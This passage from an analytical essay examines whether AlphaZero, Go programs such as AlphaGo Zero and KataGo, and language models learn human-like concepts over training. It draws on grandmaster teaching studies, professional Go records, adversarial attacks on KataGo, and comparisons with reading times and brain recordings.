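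A more serious weakness is that the study had no control group for the grandmasters, although it included a comparison with random positions for the student networks. A player who has just failed twelve puzzles and then seen the solutions has good reason to distrust the natural move in the next puzzle, whatever concept it illustrates. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the study may have primed the players to look for complicated and counterintuitive moves. They reply that grandmasters should be harder to prime than weaker players because they routinely look for hidden ideas anyway.

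That is a reasonable reply, but it doesn't replace a control. Very few players are this strong, and splitting four of them into two groups would have achieved little. Schut and colleagues could instead have tested each player at the end on some concepts that the player had not studied. An equal rise in scores on both kinds of concept would mean that the players had learned to expect AlphaZero's style of move, while a larger rise on the studied concepts would mean that they had learned something more specific. The paper's abstract describes the human study as "preliminary" and as a proof of concept, and the evidence doesn't support much more than that.

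### The bishop move that provokes a pawn

The paper's most detailed example comes from a concept on which one grandmaster improved from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4. In one puzzle, the grandmaster played the bishop move 9.Be3, which follows the usual advice to develop pieces and fight for the centre. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5 instead. Black can chase the bishop away with 9…h6, after which it retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster chose. The only apparent difference is that Black's pawn is now on h6 instead of h7.

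Whether a later sacrifice works depends on that pawn. In AlphaZero's main line, White captures a knight in the centre and recaptures with the queen, and Black then uncovers an attack on the queen. White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points for six by the usual count. White gets no immediate attack in return and continues developing pieces. White stands better because Black's pawn on h6 leaves the king vulnerable, but would be losing if the pawn were on h7.

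In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero plays the quiet queen move 21.Qd2, partly to prepare b4, a pawn sacrifice next to White's own king. Players would normally hesitate to expose their king this way. The grandmaster missed this idea too, and afterwards called the pawn advance "not natural".

A strong player would recognise every idea in both puzzles. Provoking a pawn weakness and giving up material for lasting pressure are both old ideas. Schut and colleagues agree, and say the novelty is in how AlphaZero combines them. They describe the concept broadly as using tactical weaknesses to reach long-term aims while improving the placement of the pieces. They also graphed how the concept's vector relates to the vectors for known concepts, and found links with space and with recapturing pieces. These links suggest what tends to accompany the concept, but they don't define it.

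In the discussion under *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a reader called CheckRaiseMate couldn't find a common theme in the two puzzles, and asked whether something that nobody can put into words is a concept at all or only a random mixture of information inside the network. But people often use concepts that they can't define. A chess player can recognise a promising attack long before being able to explain what makes it promising. A better test of a concept is whether examples of it help someone with new cases. On this concept the grandmaster improved by two puzzles out of four, which could be luck, as the calculation above shows.

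The preprint also describes a concept that a grandmaster did not learn. Schut and colleagues illustrate it with puzzles whose solutions are 33.g4, a pawn advance on the king's side, and 18.a4, a pawn advance on the queen's side. Both moves look ordinary, so what they have in common must lie in the plans behind them. With only four examples, a player has to guess which of many features matter. The grandmaster may have failed because the vector stands for something too foreign to human chess to convey in so few examples, or because it doesn't stand for a single idea at all. The puzzle scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

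Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that an earlier checkpoint could learn from a small set of examples, which favours ideas within reach of a learner that already knows a good deal of chess. The 97.6% of candidates they discarded presumably included a lot of noise, but may also have included real knowledge that takes longer to teach or has no simple linear form. They say that they found only a subset of AlphaZero's concepts.

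### New concept, new combination or deeper calculation

A grandmaster who plays 9.Be3 could be missing any of several things, and each calls for a different kind of help:

| What the player lacks | How this leads to 9.Be3 | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| A concept | The player has no idea that would make 9.Bg5 worth considering | Examples of the same idea in other positions |
| A combination or weighting | The player knows the ideas involved, but doesn't connect them or puts too much value on the queen | Examples of how the familiar ideas interact |
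| Calculation | The player considers 9.Bg5, but doesn't see the sacrifice on move 13 or misjudges the result | More time, or a look at the line itself |

In *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, jk_182 argues for the last of these. He suggests that strong players often know an idea and notice it in a position, but reject the move because they overlook something critical several moves later. The 9.Bg5 puzzle fits this argument, because the position after the queen sacrifice is good or bad depending on whether one pawn stands on h6 or h7. A player who doesn't calculate that far has little reason to care where the pawn is. He adds that weighing several ideas is often harder than finding them.

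The best reply is that the grandmasters improved. Their ability to calculate can't have changed much over a few dozen puzzles, so although its limits can explain why they missed so many at first, they can't easily explain why scores later rose. If the rise is real, the grandmasters must have learned something else. They may have learned which moves are worth calculating, which is a large part of having a concept in chess. But this reply depends on the rise being specific to the concepts, which is uncertain because there was no control.

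Schut and colleagues scored the student networks on the policy's first choice of move, without tree search, so deeper search can't account for their progress. However, a network may look ahead internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero. In puzzles with a clear solution, a simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's activations with 92% accuracy. Activations on that move's destination square were also unusually important for the network's output.

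The extent of this ability is disputed. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, although this varies a lot with the position. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the conclusion of Jenner and colleagues and questions whether the network does what players call calculation, which means carrying out moves in one's head and evaluating the resulting position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* argues that preferences Leela's network learned in training can override its look-ahead, so the network can represent a good continuation and still recommend another move.

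If AlphaZero's network also looks ahead, some of the vectors that Schut and colleagues found could represent the results of short calculations. A vector in layer 19 might mean roughly "this line wins back the material in three moves". It could pass the teachability test, because a student can get better at spotting such sequences by studying examples. Most players would call this sharper tactical vision rather than a new idea about chess.

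An experiment could separate the two explanations. Before any teaching, the researchers could give the players an engine that evaluates the moves they ask about but never suggests any. A player who still doesn't ask about 9.Bg5 lacks the idea, while one who asks and then plays it lacked only the calculation. Schut and colleagues similarly propose letting players try out moves against AlphaZero during the teaching phase to see why their own choice fails.

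The evidence for new combinations and weightings is stronger. In another of the paper's examples, White's queen and rooks are aimed at Black's weakened king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing with the rook, Rxh5. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen with Qc1 and regroups on the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Every grandmaster knows how to regroup pieces, but it is unusual to do so during such a promising attack on the king. Schut and colleagues suspect that people develop fixed expectations about which concepts matter in which positions, while AlphaZero switches more easily between the two sides of the board.

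If that explains most of the discoveries, AlphaZero may differ from people mainly in when it applies concepts that both have. The paper has a good answer to the objection that the discoveries are therefore not entirely new. Any description has to use existing vocabulary, so even a completely new idea will sound like a mixture of old ones. Familiar ideas can also require new judgement in a particular position, as when a player first meets a fork and a pin together.

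But if every description sounds familiar, descriptions can't show that a concept is new either. Success on new positions doesn't prove that a concept has a new ingredient. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) had language models write reusable rules for recognising winning chess positions, and 37 of the 44 rules from one model combined several known ideas. Such a combination can still be a concept of its own if teaching it helps someone who already knows the parts. The grandmasters already knew the parts, and their scores rose. The concepts found in AlphaZero therefore have some claim to be new, but they are modest, closer to a new opening plan than to the discovery that piece mobility matters.

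### Novel compared with what?

The novelty filter measures human knowledge indirectly, using the activations that human games produce inside AlphaZero's network. These activations don't record what the players were thinking. A well-known idea can be rare in the games because opponents see it coming and avoid the positions where it would work, so the filter might count it as unknown to people. The filter can also count an unknown idea as known if a grandmaster accidentally reaches a position that suits one of AlphaZero's ideas and never notices.

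The comparison also favors AlphaZero's side because the concept vectors came from positions in AlphaZero's games, which directions from those same games would naturally reconstruct better. This makes it less impressive that nearly three quarters of the teachable concepts passed the novelty filter. One check would be to use AlphaZero's games in the same way to fit vectors for ideas that human players certainly have, such as placing a knight on a protected outpost. If many of those also came out as novel, the filter would be measuring where the vectors came from.

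The method is defensible because nobody can directly read the concepts a grandmaster uses. Running both sets of games through the same network at least expresses them in the same terms, and it avoids calling something new just because nobody can name it. The first phase of the human study also offers a check that doesn't depend on activations. Three of the four players missed at least two thirds of their puzzles, and the fourth missed more than half. The puzzles therefore contained something that elite players don't reliably find, although the scores can't show whether it was a concept, a weighting or a calculation.

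Even a sound measure of novelty would go out of date, because professional players study engine games. Some of AlphaZero's habits were well known before this research began. Press and Golubev mention one of them, advancing the rook's pawn against a castled king, which Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan described in their 2019 book *Game Changer*. A concept that people lacked in 2017 may be part of ordinary preparation a few years later, and the grandmaster study was itself an attempt to teach AlphaZero's concepts to people.

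### What the late search implies for learning order

The study weakens the claim that an agent that learns in a human-like order ends up with few or no concepts that humans lack, but how much depends on what counts as a concept. If new combinations count, AlphaZero probably learned some that the best players had not mastered, even though it started with material, as humans do. If only new ingredients count, the study has not clearly shown any. Under either definition, the early learning order did not predict moves like 9.Bg5 or Qc1. Both conflict with the concepts that AlphaZero learned first, since one gives up the queen and the other takes the pressure off an exposed king.

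The study used only positions where the 512,000-step checkpoint and the final network disagreed, so it can't show that unfamiliar concepts arise only at the end of training. If, after 20,000 steps, AlphaZero had learned a useful concept that no human had, both networks would have it and would often agree on the moves that follow from it, so the search would tend to pass over those positions. Early departures from human chess could therefore be common, and both this study and the probing study, which tested mainly for concepts with human names, could still miss them.

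A late disagreement also doesn't prove that the concept behind it arrived late. The stronger network might have represented the concept for a long time and only recently given it enough weight to change its moves. The teaching experiment offers a hint of this. Schut and colleagues compared their student networks with AlphaZero's ordinary checkpoints, and estimate that self-play would have needed between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations to reach the same scores on a concept's test positions. AlphaZero was therefore choosing some of the right moves well before the 512,000-step checkpoint, even if it had not yet mastered the concept.

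Researchers with access to AlphaZero's checkpoints could use the same method to see how novelty is spread over training. They could repeat the search on earlier pairs, such as the versions after 32,000 and 64,000 steps, and compare the share of teachable concepts that pass the novelty filter at each stage. A share that started near zero and rose steadily would be consistent with AlphaZero first learning human chess and then going beyond it. A high share at 32,000 steps would mean that AlphaZero was already departing from human chess while its learning order still looked human.

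## What do Go programs know that people do not, and what do they miss?

Go adds two things to the evidence from chess. Superhuman Go programs appeared suddenly, in 2016 and 2017, so researchers can compare how people played before and after. Go also provides a clear case of amateurs understanding something that superhuman programs get wrong.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Stones of one colour that connect along the lines form a group, and the empty intersections next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills an opposing group's last liberty captures the group and takes its stones off the board. Much of the skill is judging which groups are safe, because adding a stone to a safe or doomed group usually wastes a move.

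### Move 37

AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone to press it towards the edge. In an interview reproduced in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, who was in Seoul with DeepMind's team, explains that players learn to use shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played one on the fifth, and some players suspected that the person placing its stones had made a mistake. AlphaGo's estimate of the chance that a human would choose the move was 1 in 10,000, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022).

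DeepMind first trained the policy of this version of AlphaGo to predict the moves of human experts, then improved the program with games against itself. It therefore started closer to human play than AlphaZero did, yet it played the move even though it predicted that people would almost never choose it.

Move 37 alone is weak evidence for a new concept. Professionals already knew the shoulder hit, so the move may have applied an old idea where people had ruled it out, much like the plans that Schut and colleagues extracted from AlphaZero in chess. Silver says that players now consider the move reasonable.

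### AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned Go without any human games. In the first training run, it played 4.9 million games against itself over three days. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe its play at several points in that run:

| Hours of training | What the games showed |
|---|---|
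| 3 | Greedy capturing of stones, much like a human beginner |
| 10 | A weak corner move as the most frequent choice |
| 19 | The basics of keeping groups safe, and of influence and territory |
| 47 | A corner invasion that is also common among professionals |
| 70 | A balanced game with several battles, which White won by half a point |

The corner moves in this table belong to joseki, standard corner sequences that people have worked out over centuries. The paper shows five professional joseki that appeared in AlphaGo Zero's games during training. The program didn't keep all of its human-looking preferences. It favoured the invasion at 47 hours but later came to prefer a previously unknown variation. Silver recalls in his interview that the program found the human joseki, then replaced some of them with its own, which professionals now study.

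This is direct evidence against a simple form of retention, the claim that an agent keeps the human concepts it learns during training. But a joseki is closer to a chess opening than to a concept like king safety. Players can stop using a sequence because they understand the ideas behind it better, and AlphaGo Zero may have kept those ideas while abandoning the moves. The paper dates the discovery of each joseki by its first appearance in self-play, which is a lenient standard across millions of games, though it also charts how often each sequence appeared.

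Silver and colleagues also trained a second network, with the same design, to predict moves from human games. AlphaGo Zero beat this human-trained player within its first 24 hours. They then tested how often each network's favourite move was the one a professional had actually played, and how well its value predicted the winners of professional games:

| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting winners |
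|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| AlphaGo Zero, three days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

AlphaGo Zero was worse at predicting professionals' moves but better at predicting who would win. The error in predicting the winner is the average squared gap between the network's value and the game's result, divided by four, so a network that rated every game as even would score 0.25.

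Silver and colleagues conclude that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". The move predictions only weakly support this. A program that had never seen a human game picked the professional's move about half the time, only three to five percentage points less often than a network trained to imitate people. The human-trained network was at a disadvantage because it learned from amateur games and was tested on professional ones. Its training also gave little weight to predicting winners, so the difference in the last column may partly result from that. Even so, the figures are consistent with the program and human players sharing much of their knowledge and disagreeing about a smaller set of things that matter a lot for winning.

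Two DeepMind programs also came close to providing a direct test of whether starting from human games matters. AlphaGo Master had the same network architecture and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it first learned from human games and used some handcrafted features. AlphaGo Zero won their match 89 games to 11. However, Silver and colleagues compared the programs' strength, not their concepts, so the result doesn't show whether learning from human games left Master with more human-like concepts.

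### Ladders: a late start and a familiar concept

In a ladder, the attacker leaves a group with one liberty. The defender adds a stone, which gives the group two, and the attacker takes one away. This repeats in a zigzag across the board until the group reaches the edge and dies. The group can escape if it first connects to a friendly stone, even a single one in the far corner.

Ladders are among the first things human players learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only "much later in training", which Silver and colleagues call surprising. One plausible reason is that a person can follow a ladder's zigzag by repeating one simple step, while AlphaGo Zero's network processes the board through filters that each cover 3 × 3 points. Information about a distant stone therefore has to pass through many layers before it can affect the network's evaluation of the threatened group. KataGo, a strong open-source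 program from 2019, gets extra help from an input its developer added to mark stones that a ladder can capture.

AlphaGo Zero learned ladders at a different stage of learning than people do, but as far as its games show, it ended up with the same concept. The rules of Go probably explain this. A ladder either works or fails, and a program that misreads one loses stones, so training corrects the mistake whether the program first meets ladders early or late. If the game can produce agreement with people in this way, then agreement on other concepts, such as the value of a queen in chess, may also depend little on the order in which a program learned them.

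The evidence for this reversal is less detailed than the chess results. Silver and colleagues describe what they saw in AlphaGo Zero's games, but they don't fit probes to its checkpoints or give the hour at which it learned ladders. They also don't report testing the finished program on unusual ladders, where its concept might differ from the human one.

### What professionals learned from the programs

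Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo to score each one:

$$\text{quality} = 100 - (w_{\text{AI}} - w_{\text{human}})$$

Here $w_{\text{AI}}$ is the chance of winning, in percent, after KataGo's preferred move, and $w_{\text{human}}$ is the chance after the professional's move. If those chances are 54% and 51%, the professional's move scores 97.

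The estimated quality of play barely changed from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply. But the researchers adjusted for who was playing, so their estimates mainly follow individuals over their careers. A new generation could have been stronger than the last without raising the estimates.

Professionals also departed from previously recorded games sooner. The first move that makes a game's sequence new to the database tends to come later as the record of past games grows, but after 2016 it came earlier. New moves improved too. Before the programs arrived, new moves scored about 0.61 points below familiar moves by comparable players at the same stage of the game. Afterwards, the gap was about 0.09 points.

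Shin and colleagues show that memorising the programs' moves can explain at most part of this improvement. Move quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It rose between moves 21 and 50 too, although 99% of games have left every known sequence by move 21, so players couldn't have memorised the best replies. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a natural experiment that adds evidence that the programs caused the improvement. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new software and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

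Many of the new ideas were therefore unique to machines only briefly. People had not found them in centuries of play, but could learn them within a few years, and well enough to use them in new positions. The fact that people had missed these ideas counts against exclusivity, the claim that an agent ends up with few or no concepts that people lack, but some of what they had missed was easy for them to understand.

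After losing 3–0 to AlphaGo Master in 2017, the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, said that computers had told people they were "completely wrong" about Go. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (Gobet and Sala, 2019) quotes the remark as a sign of the limits of human creativity. The record of opening moves suggests a smaller gap between what people and programs knew. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analysed 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. The mix of opening moves shifted abruptly in 2018, but the yearly rate of change soon fell back to its earlier level, and no new family of openings appeared. Openings had changed far more in the early twentieth century, without any help from machines.

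Beheim takes this as evidence that people and self-taught programs had independently converged on similar openings. But most of the analysis concerns the first two moves, and a program could match people on those and still play the corner fights that follow in new ways. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a replay of 300 years of human games, in which the players' moves matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero more often as the games became more recent. The match rate then rose steeply from 2017, when such a program became available to the public. People may therefore have already been moving towards some of the programs' strategies, but far more slowly than they did once they could learn from the programs.

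### A human trend that pointed the wrong way

A consistent difference between weak and strong players does not always continue in programs that are stronger still. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from unsettled fighting. The study measured "tension", which is high when the fates of many groups and disputed areas depend on each other.

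They treat each group and each disputed area as a point in a network. The link between points $i$ and $j$ has the strength

$$w(i,j) = e^{-d_{ij}/L_0}\;\left|\overline{\Delta_i \Delta_j}\right|\;\frac{\sqrt{E_i E_j}}{19}$$

The first factor shrinks as the distance $d_{ij}$ between $i$ and $j$ grows, on a scale $L_0$ that depends on how full the board is. To get the second, the researchers add a stone at a random empty point and record how far KataGo's forecast of who will own each area shifts ($\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_j$). They multiply the two shifts and average the product over several such stones, so this factor is large when the forecasts for $i$ and $j$ tend to shift together. The weights $E_i$ and $E_j$ account for the groups' liberties and the size of the disputed areas.

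Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of all these strengths, which grows when many strong links are connected to each other. It is 1 when four groups form two separate fights, each with a link of strength 1, and 3 when all four groups depend on each other with that same strength.

Among human players, tension falls steadily with rank, from near-beginners at 18 kyu to the strongest players at 9 dan. Beginners create more of it than random moves do. Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, breaks this trend, producing slightly more tension in the middle of the game than professionals did after 2016. Tension in professional play was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, climbed from about 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has stayed high. Professionals thus became more like the programs by creating more tension, even though strong amateurs create less of it than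 weak ones.

Cerioli and colleagues argue that the two kinds of tension have different sources. They plot each set of games by the average distance between successive moves and the number of captured stones. Beginners play close to the last move and capture many stones, so their tension comes from crowded local fights. Modern professionals and engines are far from beginners on this plot, with longer distances and fewer captures, which the researchers interpret as coordination across the whole board. If they are right, forecasts of tension from rank fail because the same measure counts both local fights and whole-board coordination.

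The separation is convincing for beginners, but it doesn't fully defend the forecast. Amateurs make fewer captures as they improve, yet the paper attributes the professionals' shift towards the engines mainly to a rise in captures. Modern professionals also play slightly closer to the previous move than those before 2016 did, and more often in contact with enemy stones. These changes are small compared with the gap between beginners and experts, but they also go against the amateur trend. Neither distance nor captures measures coordination directly, so whole-board coordination remains an interpretation of the tension that local fighting doesn't explain.

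The human trend was of some use, because Cerioli and colleagues report that tension also declines across KataGo's settings as it searches more deeply. Greater skill therefore seems to go with lower tension among people and among versions of an engine, but the engines start from a higher level of tension. To predict a player's tension, a forecaster would have needed to know the kind of player as well as its strength.

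The historical explanation is less certain. The rise began around 2008, when the best programs were only at a strong amateur level and had little to teach professionals, so AI may not explain all of it. The games that show the trend by rank come from 2018 and 2019, when many amateurs could also have learned from engines.

### Groups that amateurs read correctly

The differences between people and programs so far have mostly favoured the programs, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found one that favours people. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This opponent lost to human amateurs, but it won 97% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that searched deeply enough to be much stronger than any human, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

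An adversarial program beats KataGo by exploiting a blind spot. It lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group, then encircles and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, but this estimate collapses late, often just one move before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method from game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. Other people have since used the same method to beat several other leading programs, including Leela Zero.

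*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that people can understand the attack and easily explain to novices how to stop it. This is better evidence that people read these groups correctly than the amateurs' victories, which alone don't prove it because the opponent plays badly in general and loses for many reasons. A player who counts a group's liberties can see the danger whether the group is a ring or a straight line.

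KataGo presumably has some concept of a safe group, since it could hardly beat professionals without one. Its concept seems to match the human one in ordinary positions but to fail when a group closes into a ring. Only people have the general rule that covers both cases. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim's warning about concepts that only seem shared applies here. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for analysis since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before they did.

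KataGo's blind spot is a serious problem for any argument from learning order. AlphaGo Zero's games showed the basics of keeping groups safe after 19 hours of training, and a probe tested on ordinary games might well have detected the concept too. If AlphaGo Zero had the same blind spot, which nobody appears to have tested, both the games and the probe would have suggested that the network had learned a human concept when it had only a close substitute. It is unclear from KataGo's saved checkpoints when the substitute appeared. The method that beat the latest network also worked on a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through training, but not on an earlier one. Wang and colleagues found a different way to beat that earlier checkpoint, and conclude that each stage of training may have its own weaknesses.

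Attempts to fix the blind spot suggest that it is hard to remove. KataGo's developer began to include ring positions in its training in December 2022, and the program soon stopped losing to the original attack. But Tseng and colleagues trained new opponents that beat it with variations on the same idea. One of these won 56% of games against the newest network they tested, from May 2024, even when KataGo searched more than 65,000 positions per move. They also trained a network through nine rounds of attack and defence and built another with a different architecture, but new opponents beat both, again by capturing rings.

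To human players, these variations differ only slightly and are about equally easy to handle. The networks, however, could learn to defend against one and still lose to the next, as if they had learned dangerous shapes rather than a rule about liberties. Since the new architecture didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same misjudgement, so if neither side attacks the rings, nothing in the games corrects it.

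## Does a network's likeness to people last as training continues?

Few measurements of human likeness in chess and Go cover all of training. There are more in language and vision, because researchers can compare each checkpoint of a network with records of people reading a text or looking at a picture. An agent's early resemblance to people is some guide to how it ends up if likeness rises and stays high, but is misleading if likeness peaks and then falls.

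So far, the answer depends on what researchers compare. Large language models' word predictions become similar to those of human readers very early in training, then grow less similar. The models' internal activations start to resemble brain activity at about the same time, and mostly continue to resemble it.

### Predicting where readers slow down

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Researchers usually compare its expectations with a reader's by calculating surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word $w$ is to the model:

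$$\text{surprisal}(w) = -\log_2 P(w \mid \text{preceding text})$$

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. People tend to slow down at words they didn't expect, so if a model's predictions are human-like, its surprisal should be high at the words where readers slow down.

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, tested this on eight Pythia language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight learned from the same text in the same order, and their developers released checkpoints from throughout training. The researchers calculated surprisal at each checkpoint for two sets of English texts: ten stories that 181 people had read by pressing a key to see each new word, and 67 newspaper editorials that 10 people had read while a device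 tracked their eyes.

They then fitted two statistical models to the reading times. The first used basic predictors such as a word's length and its position in the sentence, and the second added surprisal. The measure of human likeness is the improvement:

$$\Delta LL = \log L_{\text{with surprisal}} - \log L_{\text{basic}}$$

Here $L$ is the likelihood of the observed reading times under each statistical model. A larger difference means the network's surprisal does more to explain where people slow down.

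For most of the networks, the improvement was greatest after 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens. Training continued to 143,000 steps and about 300 billion tokens, so the peak came less than 1% of the way through. After that, the networks got worse at predicting reading times even as they got better at predicting text. Size made no systematic difference at the peak, but by the end of training, larger networks fit the reading times worse. Oh and Schuler also trained some much smaller networks for 10,000 steps. The smallest of these peaked at around 2,000 steps and then levelled off, apparently because they lacked the capacity to predict text too accurately.

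Because each curve follows checkpoints of a single run, differences in design or training data can't explain the fall. The exact location of the peak is less certain. Oh and Schuler accept that it might move if word frequency were added to the basic predictors.

### Added knowledge, lost structure or a weak measure

A falling curve has at least three possible explanations, with different implications for the network's final concepts:

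| Explanation | What happens in the network | What other tests should find |
|---|---|---|
| Added knowledge | It keeps its human-like structure and learns things that people don't know | Direct tests of the human-like structure hold steady |
| Lost structure | It replaces human-like structure with something else | Direct tests of that structure get worse too |
| Weak measure | The score never tracked human-like structure closely | Another reasonable measure gives a different curve |

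An agent that gained knowledge with further training would still have the human concepts it learned early, so the gain would be evidence against exclusivity but not against retention. Losing structure would be evidence against retention.

In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2025) found the same rise and fall in fit to reading times across a wider range of language models. They attribute the fall mainly to the superhuman memory that networks gain. Suppose an early checkpoint gives "Tupelo" a probability of 1/1,024 in the sentence "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo", and a late one gives it 1/2. The word's surprisal drops from 10 bits to 1, but a reader who doesn't know where Elvis was born still slows down. The fit therefore gets worse even if the network's knowledge of English grammar hasn't changed. Consistent with this, larger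 models underpredict how much proper names slow people down. An English-speaking child hears or reads at most about 100 million words by the age of 12, while developers trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion.

The other half of Oh and Linzen's explanation is that language models can look back at every earlier word in a text, whereas people forget. Readers often get badly stuck on sentences like "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, but models show only mild difficulty, possibly because they can keep several readings open at once. Oh and Linzen note that the strongest forms of this memory develop only after considerable training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes an analysis of 34 models in which circuits for copying earlier text formed abruptly at about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, soon after Pythia's fit to reading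 times peaked. The timing is only suggestive, but if the two are connected, the same change gave the network a new ability and removed a human-like limitation. Whether that counts as added or lost structure depends on whether forgetting is part of how people understand language or only an obstacle to it.

The measure also seems weak. Simple n-gram models predict a word from only the few words before it, by counting how often each sequence occurred in a body of text. Oh and Linzen consider them too crude to model human prediction, since people draw on much longer contexts. Yet *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports that the networks that most resemble n-gram models predict reading times best. At the two-billion-token peak, a network may therefore have learned little more than which words usually go together. If so, the early likeness was shallower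 than it looked, and its later decline is weaker evidence about human-like concepts.

How human-like a network appears also depends on the layer measured. Researchers normally calculate surprisal from a network's final output, but *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) calculated next-word probabilities from the internal layers of finished models. By this measure, larger models matched human data as well as smaller ones or better, on both reading times and the N400, an electrical brain response linked to unexpected words. Larger models usually have more layers, which gives them more chances to match by luck. Still, we'd expect this result if human-like predictions remain inside the network and later layers add knowledge to them, much as Leela's chess network can represent a good continuation and then recommend another move.

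### The match with the brain's language areas

Brain recordings allow a more direct test of what happens inside a network. Researchers usually record brain activity while people read or hear sentences, then run the same sentences through the network. They fit a weighted sum of the network's activations to the activity at each point in the brain, then test how well that sum predicts brain activity for new sentences.

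AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, applied this method to five sets of brain recordings and 34 checkpoints from each of eight Pythia models. They focused on the language network, a group of areas, mostly on the left side of the brain, that respond to language but not to tasks such as arithmetic. The models' match to the recordings barely changed for the first 128 million tokens, then rose sharply and peaked between 2 and 8 billion. Over the remaining 97% of training it mostly levelled off, though it declined in some models.

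Over the same training runs, the fit to reading times got worse. So a network's predictions can become less human-like while the match between its internal activity and brain activity stays roughly steady. The worse fit doesn't independently confirm Oh and Schuler's result, because it comes from the same family of networks and the same ten stories.

AlKhamissi and colleagues tested the checkpoints on two kinds of ability to see what drives the match with the brain. Scores on grammar tests levelled off at about 4 billion tokens and tracked the brain match closely. Scores on tests of world knowledge and reasoning tracked it less well, and kept improving long after the brain match had stopped improving. The researchers conclude that language models "outgrow" the language network, because they learn the kind of knowledge it handles early and then learn things that people probably handle in other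 parts of the brain. Among studies of language, this is the best evidence that further training adds new structure rather than removing the human-like structure already learned.

The weighted sum, however, predicts brain activity from the network's activations, so it can give little or no weight to activations that have no counterpart in the brain. A network could therefore learn a great deal that no person knows without lowering its score much. A plateau, like a steady probe score, is evidence that the network retains what it shares with people, but not that it has learned nothing else. Even the evidence for retention is not conclusive, because the researchers fit new weights at every checkpoint and the network could reorganise its knowledge without changing the score. Untrained networks already scored about half as well as trained ones, so a good part of the match comes from the way these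 networks combine successive words, not from anything they learn.

An experiment on already trained models suggests why training might preserve a network's likeness to people. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers trained models further to make them less similar to brain recordings while still predicting text well. The models got worse at language tasks, especially those involving grammar and meaning. If brain-like structure helps with these tasks, ordinary training would tend to keep it. But the extra training could also have damaged other things in the models, so the experiment doesn't prove that losing the brain-like structure made them worse.

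Not every study finds a plateau. *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (2024) compared 23 finished models with brain scans and found greater similarity in those that were larger or had trained on more data. But finished models differ in many ways besides length of training. The study also used a different measure, which tests whether sentences that produce similar activity in the network also produce similar activity in the brain. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that this measure was worse than theirs at distinguishing real sentences from random strings of tokens.

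A study of people learning a new language also found a match between networks and people that grows late in training. In *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) taught 102 adults a 13-word miniature language over seven days and scanned their brains on the first day. They trained tiny two-layer networks on the same language and compared the changes between successive checkpoints with the brain scans. In a network that learned to predict the next word, early changes mostly matched sensory areas, while later changes matched the brain's language network and other higher-order areas.

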